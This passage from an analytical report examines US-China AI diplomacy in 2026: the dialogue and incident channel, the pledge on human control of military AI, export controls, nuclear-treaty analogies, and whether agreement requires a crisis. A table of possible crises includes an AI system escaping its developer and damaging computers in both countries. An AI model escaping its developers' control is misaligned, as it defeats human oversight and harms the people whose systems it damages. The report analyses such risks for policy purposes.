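The United States and China agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel in September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' descriptions of the agreement, which are nearly identical. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue". The White House uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the name does not mean the two countries have agreed to do anything about superintelligence in particular. CBS News' *Trump and Xi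 agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, also kept to "artificial intelligence".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, but not exactly what it means. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, at a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in the city the same day, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Trump's positions are consistent if he wants an arrangement between the two powers and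 no wider body. The draft superintelligence agreement also begins with these two countries, though Trump has shown no sign of wanting similar limits.

The most specific result was an agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would extend a 2024 understanding that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. But neither government put the agreement in a written statement after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither has explained how it would work. Compliance would also be very hard to check, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer has thought about a target or simply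 approved whatever the computer suggested.

Both governments were also tightening controls on technology. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, an American rule that took effect on the day of the Shenzhen talks requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. In October, China's commerce ministry had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with exemptions for technology already public. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the meeting left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved.

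| Arrangement | Level | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel and dialogue | 1 | They can only advise and discuss |
| American-Chinese dialogue and incident channel | 1 | They involve no outside inspection |
| Human involvement in military decisions | 2 at most | It has no published text |
| EU AI Act | 4 | It leaves out military AI and the great powers |
| American chip controls and China's draft controls | None | Each government acts alone |

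Export controls could help or hinder a later agreement. To enforce them, officials have to learn where chips go and who uses them, which inspectors would also need to know. But the controls give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. The draft superintelligence agreement depends on there being few chip factories, and inspectors would have to monitor any new ones too.

### Is nuclear history a good guide?

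Most of these proposals borrow from nuclear history, and critics doubt that its lessons apply to AI. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw such lessons from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. The critics she cites point out that AI has thousands of civilian uses, that private companies develop most of it, and that software is harder to track than uranium. Governments also still disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas in 1945 everyone could see what the bomb had done to Hiroshima.

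Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even if the technologies differ. It supplies ideas such as deterrence, shows which policies have failed, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss. She also thinks it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

This defence is a little too generous, because if similarities and differences both count in favour of the analogy, it is hard to see what could count against it. A better test is to ask why a nuclear policy worked and whether the same reason holds for AI. Controls on uranium and plutonium work because every bomb needs one of them, neither can be copied, and both give off detectable radiation. Chips are also essential for now, because training a leading model takes thousands of them. They are harder to detect, although few companies can make them. But a trained model is a file that thieves can copy and run without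 repeating the training, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium. Nuclear history is therefore a fairly good guide to controlling the training of AI, but a poor guide to controlling models that have leaked.

The political lessons may carry over better than the technical ones. Hatz describes work by Boudreaux and colleagues comparing the failed Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They argue that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The treaty became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. By this reasoning, the draft superintelligence agreement has a better chance with China than Baruch's plan had with Stalin, because it gives China an equal veto and does not protect the American lead.

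Other countries might still resent an agreement run by two governments. Almost every country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty even though it gives special rights to five, but the treaty also promised members help with civilian nuclear power. Scher and colleagues think that even one exception like India, Pakistan or Israel would be unacceptable in an agreement on superintelligence, so they propose much harsher enforcement rules than the treaty's.

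### Does it take a crisis?

Chesterman thinks major institutional change requires a crisis, so he is doubtful about such change for AI. Climate change is a slow crisis, and governments have found it hard to act even though scientists largely agree about the problem. He thinks AI may be harder still, because it moves fast and there is no such agreement.

In all of Chesterman's examples, such as the League of Nations, an institution followed a crisis. A fair test would also count the crises that produced little, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. He accepts the ozone treaty as an exception and mentions a more recent change that followed a warning rather than a disaster. By mid-2026, worries about AI and cybersecurity had led the Trump administration to arrange for government checks on leading models before their release. The checks were voluntary, but they suggest that governments can take small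 steps without a catastrophe.

Another difficulty, Chesterman writes, is that a handful of companies decide what to build and when to release it. A crisis that frightened governments would change little unless they were prepared to overrule those companies. But most of the companies are in the United States or China, so two governments could reach nearly all of them.

Waiting for a crisis to bring about an agreement is risky. Suppose each serious AI accident has a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity, and each one that humanity survives has a 30 per cent chance of leading to an effective agreement. The chance that humanity is wiped out before it reaches an agreement is then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3), or 27 per cent. If having a treaty already drafted raised the 30 per cent to 60 per cent, that chance would fall to 16 per cent. This is the best argument for drafting detailed treaties before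 anyone is ready to sign them. After Hiroshima, governments took radical proposals seriously for only a few years, and they spent much of that time working out what to propose.

The cause of a crisis matters as much as its size. The judgements in this table are rough.

| Crisis | Could the world survive it? | Likely effect on the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system escapes its developer and damages computers in both countries | Yes, if people can still shut it down | Together, because both are victims and neither intended it |
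| Terrorists use AI to make a biological weapon | Probably, depending on the germ | Together if the culprits are known, and otherwise mutual suspicion |
| A cyberattack using AI cuts off power to several cities | Yes | Apart, if either suspects the other |
| A military AI raises a false alarm | Only if someone recognises the mistake in time | Uncertain, though the Cuban missile crisis led to a direct line between leaders |
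| One country announces a decisive breakthrough | At first | Apart, because the leader has little reason to share and the other may want to attack |

The most useful crisis would be an accident that was frightening, limited and clearly unintended. It would show each government that its own AI could harm it, so both sides would rather stop the race than try to win it. Nobody can count on such an accident happening first, and causing one deliberately would be reckless.

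However, governments can influence how they interpret an accident. Suppose an AI system shuts down American ports, and officials think there is an even chance that China did it on purpose. They would learn almost nothing from a denial, because China would deny it either way. Now suppose China offers computer records that an innocent government could produce 90 per cent of the time and a guilty one could fake 20 per cent of the time. If China provides records that look genuine, the chance that it is guilty falls from 50 to 18 per cent. The incident channel agreed in September would therefore be much more useful if the two governments settled in advance which records they would hand over and how the other side could check them.
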